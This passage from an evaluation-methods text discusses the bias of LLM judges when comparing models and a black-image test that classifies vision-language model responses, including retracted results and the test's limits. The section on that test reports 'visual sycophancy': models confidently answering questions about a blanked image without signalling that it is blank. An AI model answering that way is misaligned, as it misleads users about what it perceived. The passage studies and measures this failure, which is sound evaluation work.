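Comparing two models is riskier than estimating one model's score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using a model judge to mark the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but correcting both scores with the same judge error rates put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. Using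 separate error rates for each model avoided the false conclusion that Gemma was less accurate, but the same formula then gave intervals too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator of the correction, s − f, for each model. It is 0.75 in the invented example and 0.55 with the higher false-pass rate. For Gemma's biology answers it was 0.09 with one judge, so an error of one point in the raw pass rate would become an error of about 11 points in the corrected estimate. Correction can't make the estimate reliable when the test is that weak, and the tester should make a weaker claim or find a better test.

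### Three scores applied in sequence

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, combine measurements differently. They replace the image with a black rectangle of the same size and sort each image-question pair into one of four types by how the model responds. The scheme covers wrong answers as well as correct ones.

The first score measures whether the model detects that the image is missing. Hong and Quan take six fixed sentences, such as "The image is completely black", and calculate the probability the model assigns to each with the real image and with the black one. The score is the largest rise in average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) when the black image replaces the real one. It must exceed 1.5, meaning the sentence's tokens become about 4.5 times as probable on average.

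The second score measures how much the image affects the model's output. At each token of the response, Hong and Quan compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the real image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference. They average the divergence over the 30% of positions where it is largest, and the average must exceed 1.0.

The last step depends on whether a model judge classifies the model's reply to the black image as an answer or a refusal. A third score, the competition score, measures how much more probable the model's reply was than the refusal sentence with the largest rise, but it is not used to decide the type.

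| Type | Registers the black image | Output depends on the image | Reply to the black image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

The shares come from nine open models, each given the same 1,000 questions. Robust refusal is the desired behaviour, so only three of the types are failures. The models differed widely, with Qwen3-VL-32B showing robust refusal in 98.0% of pairs and Pixtral-12B showing visual sycophancy in 71.8%.

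An earlier version of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9% and robust refusal at zero. It used the competition score for the last step and treated any reply more probable than a refusal sentence as an invented answer. But a model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when the reply is a refusal. The rule mislabelled 4,299 refusals, and Hong and Quan withdrew the figures.

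The scheme assumes that a model's response to a black image shows how it used the real one, which is doubtful. A model that mistakes the yellow buoy for a ball could still refuse to answer when the image is black, and the scheme would label this robust refusal. If a model sees the ball in the photograph but also invents one in the black image, the scheme could label it visual sycophancy.

An answer can also be true of both images. In one published example, Llama-3.2-11B correctly says there are no skis in a photograph and gives the same answer for the black image. The scheme labels this a language shortcut, although the model may have checked the photograph.

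The types are only weakly related to whether an answer is right. Accuracy with the real images was 66.6% for perceptual blindness, 69.4% for language shortcuts, 69.9% for visual sycophancy and 73.4% for robust refusal. Among correct answers, the four shares would be about 5%, 18%, 28% and 49%, almost the same as for all pairs. The 49% for robust refusal is not the share of correct answers that were grounded.

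The shares also depend on choices made in advance. Moving the second threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 raises the share of language shortcuts from 7.0% to 47.7%. Replacing the black image with random noise lowers Pixtral-12B's visual sycophancy from 71.8% to 33.5%, but raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 25.5% to 46.2%. The first two scores need the model's full probabilities, which rules out most closed models.

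Hong and Quan had two people, who did not see the scores, compare the models' replies to the real and black images for 150 pairs. The first score predicted well whether a reply acknowledged the problem with the image (AUROC 0.885), and the second predicted moderately well whether the answer had changed (0.749). In 20 of the 25 visual sycophancy cases on which the two people agreed, the reply was a direct answer with no hint that the image was blank, so a tester with only the text would not have known that the model had registered the blank image. These checks support the scores as measures of how models respond to a missing image, but they do not test whether the answers about the real images were grounded.

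### The tests side by side

For the blind run, a pass means that the model is right with the image and wrong without it.

| Test | What a pass shows | Main false pass | Main false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind run | The image made a difference to the answer | The model misread the image and was lucky | The model saw the evidence but could also have answered from the text |
| Justification | The model described the decisive fact correctly | The model chose from the wording and described the evidence afterwards | The model left out or misdescribed something it had used |
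| Classification follow-up | The model can identify the evidence when asked | The follow-up drew attention to evidence the model had not used | The wording was unclear, or the follow-up was harder than the original question |
| Localisation follow-up | The model can find the evidence | The model guessed a likely place, or found the object without recognising it | The model had trouble with coordinates or a small object |
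| Description | The model can report the decisive fact without seeing the options | The model inferred the fact from the question or the scene | The model left out a detail it had seen |
| Image change | The answer depends on what the tester changed | The model reacted to traces of the edit or matched the options to objects anywhere in the picture | The edit was unconvincing, or it weakened the model's support for its answer without changing the answer |
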